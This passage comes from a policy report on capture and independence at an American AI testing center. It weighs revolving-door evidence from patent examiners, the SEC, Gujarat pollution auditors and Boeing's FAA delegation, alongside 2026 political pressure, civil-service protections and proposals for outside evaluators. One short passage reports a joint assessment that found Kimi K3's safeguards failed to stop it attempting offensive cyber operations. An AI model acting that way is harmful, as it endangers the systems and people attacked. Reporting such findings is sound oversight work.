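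*Capture* means steering an oversight body towards the interests of the industry it oversees or of the political superiors who have power over its staff. At CAISI there is more public evidence of capture by political superiors than by industry, because the center lost two directors and stopped publishing most of its results within a few months in 2026.

### Leniency or a display of skill

*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) describes two opposite ways that officials could respond to the hope of a better-paid job in industry. Under the "human capital" hypothesis, they work harder and more aggressively, because tough cases show off their expertise. Under the "rent seeking" hypothesis, they make less effort in order to win favour with future employers.

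The prospect of a job at an AI developer could affect a tester's work differently depending on the task. The tester might search hard for hidden ways around a model's safeguards, since that is a skill the developer would pay for, but hesitate to argue that a flaw is serious enough to delay a release, since a delay would cost the developer money.

Officials can also absorb an industry's outlook without wanting a job in it. ProMarket gives the example of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), who constantly hear companies' defence lawyers express scepticism about investors' lawsuits but almost never deal with the lawyers who bring them. An evaluator who talks to developers' staff every week could similarly adopt their view of which risks matter, and recusal rules would not prevent this.

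### Patent examiners and their future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked about a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them and to the law firms some of those examiners later joined. Inventors usually hire such firms to file their applications, and the firm's name is on the cover sheet of the examiner's letters.

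Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate. Examiners in the sample granted 63% of all applications. The lower figures come from the strictest analysis, which compares an examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, and adjusts for some firms filing stronger applications.

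The gap could still have an innocent cause. An examiner might admire a firm's work, approve more of it and later apply for a job there. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for patterns that admiration would not explain:

- Examiners also favoured other firms close to the one that hired them, which they might have seen as possible employers. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code.
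- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left for law firms were more generous to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed in government were not.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that weaker inventions got through.

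The patent office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, so examiners could not simply pick easy cases from firms they liked.

Tabakovic and Wollmann found no proof of explicit deals, and think unspoken understandings or social norms could produce the same results. They don't recommend banning moves to industry, because a ban could deter talented people from joining the patent office, and because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even if it biases them.

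Many of these patent examiners resemble the people CAISI recruits. They have technical degrees, often come straight from university and can earn much more outside government. Their supervisors have little time to check their work. An AI evaluation is done by a team and takes far longer than examining one patent file, so one lenient member has less control over the result, as long as the others look at the same evidence.

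### Securities and bank regulators

The SEC study suggests the opposite. deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. According to IR Magazine, they measured toughness by the share of investors' losses that the SEC collected as damages, the likelihood of criminal proceedings and the likelihood that the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. All three were higher when the lawyer later joined a firm that defends clients against the SEC.

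The overall pattern fits the human capital hypothesis, though deHaan and colleagues also found some evidence of rent seeking. Court is public, so litigators who are tough there can impress future employers. The study did not show how lawyers treated defendants whose law firms later hired them, which is the comparison that revealed favoritism by patent examiners. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, accepted the findings but told The New York Times that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

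In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) judged the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive. They were more worried about the heads of the SEC's divisions, who set priorities for their staff. A biased division head can affect more cases than a biased trial lawyer, because the head can decide which cases the staff never bring.

Most research on bank examiners has not found capture. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues (2014) compared federal and state examiners, who by rule take turns inspecting the same banks on a fixed schedule. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers attributed the gap to concern for local economies and differences in resources, and found no support for the revolving door as a cause.

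*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) examined the career histories of bank regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. The pattern makes more sense if banks hire regulators for their understanding of complicated rules.

Both banking studies compare states or periods, so neither could easily detect an examiner who favoured one bank. Studies of credit-rating analysts, who work for private companies, do match individuals to their future employers. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, analysts gave slightly higher ratings to companies they later joined, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. One of the studies also found that the analysts who moved were more accurate overall, so a person can be better than average at the job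 and still favour one company.

For a testing center, this argues for recusal from particular companies' models more than for a general suspicion of people with industry careers.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The strongest experimental evidence concerns outside auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private firm every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which the researchers worked with the regulator to change that arrangement for about half of 473 factories, selected at random.

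The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the selected factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers returned to some factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (fine solid particles in smoke), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

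Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from the system, not from better auditors. But the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

Gujarat's auditors measured a known quantity against a fixed limit, and many of them probably invented numbers. An AI evaluator under similar pressure could produce a favorable result without lying, by stopping the search early or using a weaker set-up that brings out less of what the model can do. Repeat tests are therefore more important for AI than for smoke emissions, but also harder to interpret.

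The experiment is directly relevant to any scheme in which developers hire their own testers. Scale AI's original plan allowed developers to withhold their results from the government, which gave them even more control than a Gujarat factory had.

### Boeing employees as the FAA's representatives

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that aircraft are safe, and Congress allows it to delegate much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees worked in a unit that acted for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office of about 45 staff. Boeing selected the unit's members, paid them and decided their promotions.

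Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS until after the first crash.

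The House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot judged the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who served as FAA representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency. When Boeing surveyed such representatives in 2016, 39% of those who answered perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

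The committee also gave examples of FAA managers who overruled the agency's engineers after Boeing objected. Federal employment alone did not protect the engineers' judgment, because their managers could set it aside.

The inquiries disagreed about whether delegation itself was at fault. An expert panel appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and had a good safety record. An international team of aviation authorities, reporting in October 2019, thought extensive delegation could be safe if the FAA was closely involved, but found that the agency knew too little about MCAS on the 737 MAX to assess it independently.

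In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, and the law forbids managers to interfere with them.

Boeing's representatives had formal power to make findings for the government. No AI company's staff have that power, and CAISI does not certify models. But officials may come to rely on developers' own testing. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit that studies the security of machine learning, raised a similar concern with Fortune, that the foxes might end up guarding a chicken house they had designed and built in secret (Goldman 2026, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything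 Biden did*).

### Influence on AI policy

Research on AI policy deals mostly with lobbying and access. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about how the industry influences American policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence over academics and nine mentioned control of information. These counts reflect what experts worry about and do not measure how often each method works.

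In 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported that AI developers attended dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, while civil society groups had much more limited ways to take part. Developers had a practical claim to extra meetings because they would have to carry out the rules, but unequal access can shape a text even when no one behaves improperly.

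The fullest American example from 2026 is the argument over Anthropic's Mythos model. Transformer reports that after the Commerce Department restricted the model, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes Baasch as continuing the work of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Chris Fall, then the center's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic.

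If the industry influenced that decision, it did so through senior officials rather than the testers, and a company with access to the Treasury Secretary has little need to win over an evaluator.

The industry has not consistently tried to weaken the center either. In June 2026, OpenAI called on policymakers to strengthen it. The company may sincerely want competent testing, and it may also prefer a voluntary center to a regulator that could block its products.

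People also move between the center and the industry. Goldman reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the center's first director, left after Trump's inauguration and later joined Anthropic. Paul Christiano, the center's head of AI safety, previously led alignment work on OpenAI's models. These moves show contact and shared experience, but not that either person judged a company's model too leniently.

### Limits of the comparison with AI testing

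Asaf Eckstein, Ziv Granov and Ariel Shillo argue in *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) that the effects of the revolving door seem to differ from one agency to another. They found that 495 of 6,430 directors and senior executives at the largest listed American companies had previously worked in government. Only 128 had stayed in the same sector. Many came from the military and the Federal Reserve, and few or none from the FAA or the Environmental Protection Agency.

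The data show who moved but not how anyone behaved in office. They also cover only each company's most senior people, so they would miss a government evaluator who became an ordinary research engineer at an AI company.

Several features of AI testing make it unsafe to carry a number over from another field:

- Few companies build frontier models, and they compete with one another. A tester who hopes to join one of them could please it by being harsh on a rival.
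- Companies give the center access by choice. Its leaders could soften a finding to keep that access, even if no one on the staff wants an industry job. Patent examiners face no such pressure, because inventors have to come to them.
- Some evaluators choose government work because they are worried about AI. They may lean towards finding danger, and a study that looked only for leniency would miss it.
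- The pay gap is much larger than at the patent office, which could strengthen either of the two hypotheses.

The center has also completed too few evaluations for a statistical study like the one on patents. It had finished just over 40 evaluations of developers' models by May 2026, according to Goldman, compared with a million patent decisions. Even a large bias could look like chance in 40 cases. Outsiders cannot begin to study the question without the results, most of which the center has never published.

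### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the center. He was out of the job four days after starting. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

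Officials and reporters have given different accounts of his removal:

- The Washington Post reported that the White House removed Burns after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk.
- Unnamed administration officials told reporters that no one had informed them of the appointment, Goldman writes.
- The Commerce Department gave no reason. In Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, sources say the department selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork, and an official says only that it decided to "move in a different direction".

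These accounts can all be true. White House officials may have learned of the appointment late, objected to Burns's former employer and told the department to find someone else. But the claim that Anthropic was the reason rests on anonymous sources.

If this account is right, the case shows that political superiors can treat an industry background as a mark of disloyalty. The ethics rules, by contrast, would have kept Burns out of tests of Anthropic's models for a year, unless the department gave permission, and let him do the rest of the job. That restriction would have been awkward for a director, since Anthropic is one of the main companies the center tests, and an official could fairly have objected to the appointment on those grounds. No published account gives that as the reason.

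Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In its public statement in April, the department praised his "scientific leadership" but did not describe the appointment as temporary.

Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The evidence is much weaker for Fall, because the news reports on his departure describe a resignation and don't mention any pressure to leave.

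Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not named one by November.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 1 May 2026 NIST published the center's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. That month the Commerce Department removed a web page about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation, according to Transformer. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its reports.

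Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal story in which unnamed sources described a pause while the administration carried out the June executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who ordered the pause, amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

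Security is a plausible reason to withhold some findings, since a report on how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same. Security is a weaker reason to withhold a safety rating, or a finding that a Chinese model repeats state propaganda. The administration had told the center in its own AI Action Plan to publish such findings about Chinese models "as appropriate", and Khanna complained that the center had stopped.

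Despite the halt, the center and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Publishing a critical report on a foreign model, and with a foreign partner, may have been easier than publishing one on an American company's product.

Members of both parties objected. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's new role in testing but asked the administration to let the center publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help later researchers and that the center's published work on DeepSeek's security flaws lets businesses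 avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Publication also protects the evaluators. If a superior changes a conclusion before release, outside experts may notice that it does not match the evidence. When results stay inside the government, only insiders can notice the mismatch, and they risk their jobs by speaking out.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be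 closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

The president's advisers are entitled to take an interest in CAISI's work, because it is part of a cabinet department and no statute makes it independent. The critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the tech industry. Neither former official is reported to have described a case in which that happened.

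An informal reporting line makes such a case harder to detect. When a department formally transfers an office, there is usually an order stating who directs the staff and who approves their reports. Under an informal arrangement, a scientist may receive a request from the White House without knowing whether NIST's director has agreed to it, and a later investigator may find no record of who asked for a change.

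Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some force, because the center was distant from the White House in 2026 and its tests of Anthropic's models barely affected the decision to restrict them. Evaluators who brief the president's advisers in person at least have a chance to correct a technical mistake before it becomes policy.

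But the officials who gain most from that access are also the easiest to pressure. Developers might share less if they expected test results to reach political staff, especially after the administration's dispute with Anthropic. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Fortune in May that she feared evaluations would become "another political tool". By November, the promised benefits had not appeared, and the center still had no permanent head or larger budget.

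The AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill, would write the center's existing duties into law. Transformer argues that this would help insulate the center from politics. It would make the center harder to abolish, but listing its duties would not by itself stop the White House from replacing a director or holding back a report. To prevent that, Congress would have to add a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish.

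### Who can resist pressure without losing the job

An evaluator's protection against dismissal depends on the type of appointment. The main rules are in chapter 75 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, and the Trump administration has changed several related regulations since 2025.

| Status | Grounds for dismissal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Career employee, after probation | Misconduct, poor performance or another cause related to the work | To the Merit Systems Protection Board |
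| Probationary employee | Almost any lawful reason | Very narrow, mainly for claims of partisan or marital-status discrimination |
| Term employee, after the first year | As for career staff until the end date, when the job simply ends | To the board, but not when the term expires |
| Schedule Policy/Career | At will | None to the board |

A career employee normally gets 30 days' written notice, at least seven days to reply and a written decision. The employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the agency to reinstate them. These rights take longer to earn in some jobs outside the competitive service, where nonveterans usually need two years of service.

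Probationary staff have few of these rights. Under an executive order in effect since April 2025, their jobs also end when probation ends unless the agency certifies in writing that they should stay. A manager can therefore remove an evaluator who is on probation by letting the period end without a certification. In December 2025 OPM proposed to hear probationary employees' appeals itself instead of leaving them to the board.

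A new office is especially exposed because most of its staff are new. In February 2025 the administration planned to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, according to Lawfare. Most of the staff at NIST's AI Safety Institute were still on probation, and Fortune (2025) warned that the cuts might end the institute, but it survived.

Term employees gain real protection after a year, but only until the term ends, and the agency does not have to give a reason for not extending it. An evaluator near the end of a two-year term who hopes for another two years has much the same reason to avoid offending a superior as someone on probation.

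Schedule Policy/Career covers career employees whose work the president considers confidential or closely involved in making or advocating policy. OPM issued the final rule in February 2026 and expected it to cover about 50,000 positions. Their agencies can dismiss these employees for failing to carry out the president's policies, though they do not have to support him personally. Whistleblowers among them have to rely mainly on their own agency, instead of the independent Office of Special Counsel, to enforce the ban on retaliation.

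That definition might cover a team leader who advises on standards or recommends restrictions, but it does not seem to cover a scientist who only runs tests. The staff whose judgment matters most to AI oversight are therefore the most likely to lose protection.

Detailees and contractors have even less job protection. An agency can end an IPA assignment at any time and can usually cancel a contract for its own convenience. But they have another employer to pay them, so a professor on loan may find it easier to disagree with a superior than an employee who depends on a federal salary.

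Legal protection also does not keep an agency from losing experienced staff. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut the workforce by a third and forced out nearly all the senior career officials at CISA, one of the agencies responsible for the new classified testing. Scientific American's *Trump administration ousts top NIH infectious disease leaders* reported that 16 of the 27 institutes and centers at the National Institutes of Health then lacked permanent directors. Some of the former directors had retired or resigned, and dismissal rules do not apply to people who leave under pressure.

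The rules protect an employee's job but not their findings. Even when a career scientist has full appeal rights, a supervisor can order them to leave a result out of a report, or can assign the next evaluation to someone else.

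## Ways to combine outside expertise with federal control

Britain and the European Union already mix officials with outside AI specialists, and several American groups have proposed ways for the United States to do the same. The arrangements differ in who runs the tests, who judges the results, who pays and who is barred from taking part.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute runs tests with its own staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put their number at roughly 100 in May 2026. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations teams. The government has backed the institute with £360 million and in October 2026 promised another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

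Most specialists at the AI Security Institute earn no more than CAISSI could pay its own. The institute's August 2026 vacancy notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), gives a usual pay range of £65,000 to £145,000. The upper figure is about $195,000, almost the same as the top of the range CAISSI advertised in December 2025. The institute adds a technical allowance to an ordinary civil service salary. At the highest level, the salary is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395, so the allowance nearly doubles a specialist's pay without raising anyone else's.

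The pay gap between the AI Security Institute and the US federal government appears at senior levels. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* notice lists a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, or up to about $320,000, while total pay on the US general scale cannot normally exceed $250,600. Its *Director AISI* notice lists only £100,000 to £162,500, so the institute is offering its head of research more than its director.

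Britain's institute may also be able to offer jobs to people of any nationality, and it sponsors their security clearance, though they should normally have lived in Britain for five years. Xander Davies, an American, leads one of its red teams, a job for which CAISI could not hire a Briton.

British law normally requires fair and open competition for civil service posts. Recruits to AI companies often start work within a week of applying, so in 2024 the institute asked the civil service regulator, the Civil Service Commission, for help. Under the resulting arrangement, described in the commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the commission approves a class of jobs in advance. The institute may then fill a limited number of them without open competition, as long as it holds technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitors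 each use and publishes the more senior appointments. Such exceptions can bring in specialists for up to two years, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Civil Servants* (2025).

Outside firms do some of the work of Britain's AI Security Institute. Its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, brought in evaluators such as Apollo Research and Faculty AI in 2023. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that the institute help set requirements for private testing firms and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. They concede that ministers would first have to widen the institute's remit, which is now security research.

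### British conflict rules and the limits of consent

Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic. He agreed to sell his holdings in companies that fell within the institute's work, and The New York Times reports that he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined. Anthropic's value has since risen from about $4 billion to hundreds of billions. Appointees in DSIT, the science department that has housed the institute, must declare their own and close relatives' interests. The institute's researchers are civil servants, so they must follow the general civil service rules on outside interests. Britain has no close equivalent of section 208, the American criminal law on financial conflicts.

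In 2026 Matt Clifford, chair of another British agency, the public research funder ARIA, took a global lobbying job at Anthropic and planned to keep his post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked ministers in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal to manage. Clifford resigned. Nobody has alleged that he acted improperly, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, and ARIA maintains that the barrier between his two roles held. In a follow-up letter, UK Parliament's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*, Onwurah asks whether the government's checks can catch a conflict before it approves an appointment.

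The institute has no legal power to obtain a model. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite. Access resumed after 17 days. Good pay and skilled staff could not have shortened the wait, because the developers were free to refuse.

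British ministers also have no special power to stop a dangerous release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) recommends legislation to fill both gaps. Under its proposal, the government, answerable to Parliament, would decide which risks are acceptable, and the institute would advise. Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee requested.

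### The European Union's AI Office and scientific panel

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain lacks. Its AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, puts the European Commission in charge of the rules for general-purpose AI models, a role it carries out through its AI Office. Many of the office's technology specialists are *contract agents*, temporary employees who can usually serve for up to six years and must normally be citizens of a member state. The Commission also buys outside help, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, including tests for chemical, biological and cyber risks.

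Article 68 of the act adds a scientific panel of outside experts. The Commission chooses them for their expertise, and they must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publish a declaration of interests. Implementing Regulation 2025/454 allows up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms.

An investigation that starts with the panel runs as follows:

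1. The panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union and sends the AI Office a "qualified alert" under Article 90.
2. The Commission decides whether to act on the alert. It can demand documents from the developer.
3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can require access to it, including to source code.
4. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. They must meet the same independence test as panel members.
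5. The Commission judges the results. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, so little is known about how they work in practice.

The European rule excludes people whom American law would admit. Under section 208, an engineer with a large stake in Google could still test a small developer's model if the result would not affect Google, but the European panel could not take a current Google employee for any purpose. This exclusion makes the panel's advice easier to trust but shuts out the people who know the newest models best. Academics are the obvious alternative, but the Commission then has to decide how much company funding a professor's laboratory can accept before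 the professor stops being independent.

### American proposals compared

None of the main American proposals would give outsiders the final decision, but they differ on which outsiders would be brought in and how those people would be paid.

| Proposal | Who runs the tests | Who judges the results | Who pays | Who may not take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI Reserve Corps | Specialists called up from outside jobs | Agency officials | The agency; employers may add to pay | Anyone without a clearance, or with a conflict in the matter |
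| IPA loans from companies | Company staff on loan | Agency officials | The company and agency can share the cost | Anyone with a conflict in the matter |
| Tech Force Reserve | Part-time technologists, though mainly to install AI | Agency officials | The Department of War in a pilot | Anyone with a conflict in the matter |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Accredited private auditors | The auditors, under federal oversight | Developers, through fees | Firms without accreditation |
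| FFRDC assessors | Research center staff | Cleared federal agencies | The government | Centers that depend on developers' money |

### A reserve of cleared experts

LawAI designed its reserve corps for emergencies, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, but its members could also help with an urgent model test. A program office in one agency would recruit specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits and put them through security clearance while they kept their jobs. They would train with federal agencies, perhaps twice a year, at exercises held alongside AI conferences. In a crisis, the office would call up those with the right skills as special government employees.

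The reserve corps plan would complete the slowest steps before a crisis. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 100 reservists would cost at least $500,000. Reservists could keep their outside salaries. LawAI wants Congress to create a hiring authority for the corps so that reservists could do regular staff work, which outside experts and consultants cannot do.

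LawAI compares four homes for the corps:

- The White House carries prestige, but a new president could easily drop the programme.
- The Energy Department has deep scientific expertise but is not mainly an emergency agency.
- Homeland Security has emergency powers, but several frontier-company researchers told LawAI they would be less willing to work for it.
- NIST understands the technology through CAISSI, which may be too small to take on the job.

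Former officials warned LawAI that civilian reserves are prone to confusion, because members come from different institutions and may not know who is in charge. Joint exercises are meant to reduce that risk.

Conflicts of interest are harder to fix with training. A reservist who still works for OpenAI could not test its models without a waiver. Without one, if an OpenAI model caused the crisis, ethics officials would have to exclude the people who knew it best. LawAI suggests preparing information barriers and case-by-case waivers in advance. A barrier can keep a reservist away from a rival's secrets, but it does not satisfy section 208 if the reservist still works on a matter that affects the employer. The company's engineers could still explain the model to officials as company representatives, without joining the government team.

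### Company staff on loan

LawAI's other main proposal would let companies lend staff to the government, as universities already can under the IPA. Congress gave the Defense Department a similar power, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2017. LawAI would either amend the IPA or copy the defence exchange for civilian agencies. Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, also wants to extend the exchange to AI jobs across the government.

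An agency would identify useful companies and sign agreements to borrow their staff before it needed anyone. When a developer offered a model, the agency would call in one of those employees and split the salary with the company. The change would remove the IPA's ban on borrowing staff from for-profit companies. It would leave the conflict-of-interest rules in place, but LawAI suggests that Congress may have to loosen those too.

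Critics fear that companies would use loaned employees to influence their own oversight. LawAI notes that Senator Chuck Grassley began a review of privately employed people in federal posts over such concerns, but argues that emergency work is short and mostly technical, which leaves less room for abuse than a general policy job.

That reply is weaker for model testing, because an assignee who decides how many attempts a model gets, or which tools it may use, can change the result without making a policy decision. LawAI's proposed safeguards are shorter assignments, reports to Congress and a ban on policy decisions and rulemaking. None of these would stop a company employee from deciding that a test had gone on long enough. Congress could prevent this by also barring assignees from evaluating models made by their employer or its direct rivals, but at a center that tests frontier models, this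 would leave them little to evaluate.

LawAI considered limiting the loans to declared emergencies but saw two problems. Agencies tend to stretch the meaning of an emergency, and they could not use the loans to recruit people before one occurred.

### The Tech Force Reserve and special pay

Mahmood's Tech Force Reserve would also use special government employees, but its main purpose is to help agencies adopt AI. Congress would give the Department of War $100 million, ten times CAISI's yearly budget, for a pilot that covers pay and clearances. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth could start a smaller version now under existing law.

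The plan lets technologists serve without leaving their companies. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a reservist from an AI company could advise a department that might buy the company's products. Section 208 would bar the reservist from working on such a purchase, but they would still learn what the department needs and how it chooses suppliers. Public Citizen, which thinks the government already overuses special government employees, would probably object to a standing corps of them.

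Mahmood proposes a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" authority to help CAISI keep senior staff of its own, which neither a reserve nor a loan does. Modelled on an authority the Pentagon has had since 2003, it would let each agency head or chief AI officer hire up to 20 experts outside the normal hiring rules and pay them above the normal range. Twenty such posts would nearly match the center's whole staff of late 2025. They would also need funding, because the authority would allow higher pay without increasing the budget.

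### An evaluation clearinghouse

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditing firms against minimum standards. Developers that opted in would pay fees into a common fund and would no longer choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would assign a firm to test each model.

The design resembles the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, which also repeated some of the auditors' tests. A clearinghouse that did not do this might achieve less. The law also required Gujarat's factories to have an audit. In a voluntary scheme, a developer that expected a harsh report could stay out, and the clearinghouse would depend on fees from companies that were free to leave.

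The proposal would avoid the constraints of CAISI's small budget and federal pay limits because the auditors would work for private firms. Congress would still have to pass a law letting the clearinghouse spend the fees, since federal agencies must normally hand the money they collect to the Treasury.

The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and that private auditors under public supervision could preserve some neutral expertise. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body, so a president who could replace its leaders could influence which firms it accredits and which models it assigns to them. Random assignment under published rules would make that harder.

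Mingyan Liu's plan to bring federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) into the government's classified tests would leave the final decision with cleared agencies, as in the federal security program for cloud software. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that adding another assessor takes time and money but considers this manageable because the centers it names already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The 30-day cap on early access limits the plan more than the added time and expense do.

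### What a bill would have to change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would write CAISSI's duties into law, is an obvious place for new hiring powers. The provision could be short, like one LawAI cites from a 2022 defence act that lets the Secretary of State appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. To help recruit AI specialists, a similar clause would have to exempt the center from the usual rules on both selection and pay. OPM could relax the selection rules without Congress, but statutes fix most of the pay limits.

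LawAI would also exempt these appointments from the ordinary rules on dismissal, so that an agency could quickly remove poor performers. That may be reasonable for a reservist who serves for three weeks, but it would remove the protection that makes it safer for a permanent evaluator to report an unwelcome result. Congress could grant the exemptions on hiring and pay but not the one on dismissal.

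Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again.

### One evaluation team, role by role

Suppose CAISI has 30 days to test an unreleased model for chemical and cyber risks. The table shows a possible team under existing law. The law requires a federal official for some decisions but seldom a permanent one, so the main arguments for permanent staff are job protection and continuity.

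| Role | Best fit | Alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of evaluation, who approves the finding | Permanent official | Term employee | May fear losing an extension after an unwelcome finding |
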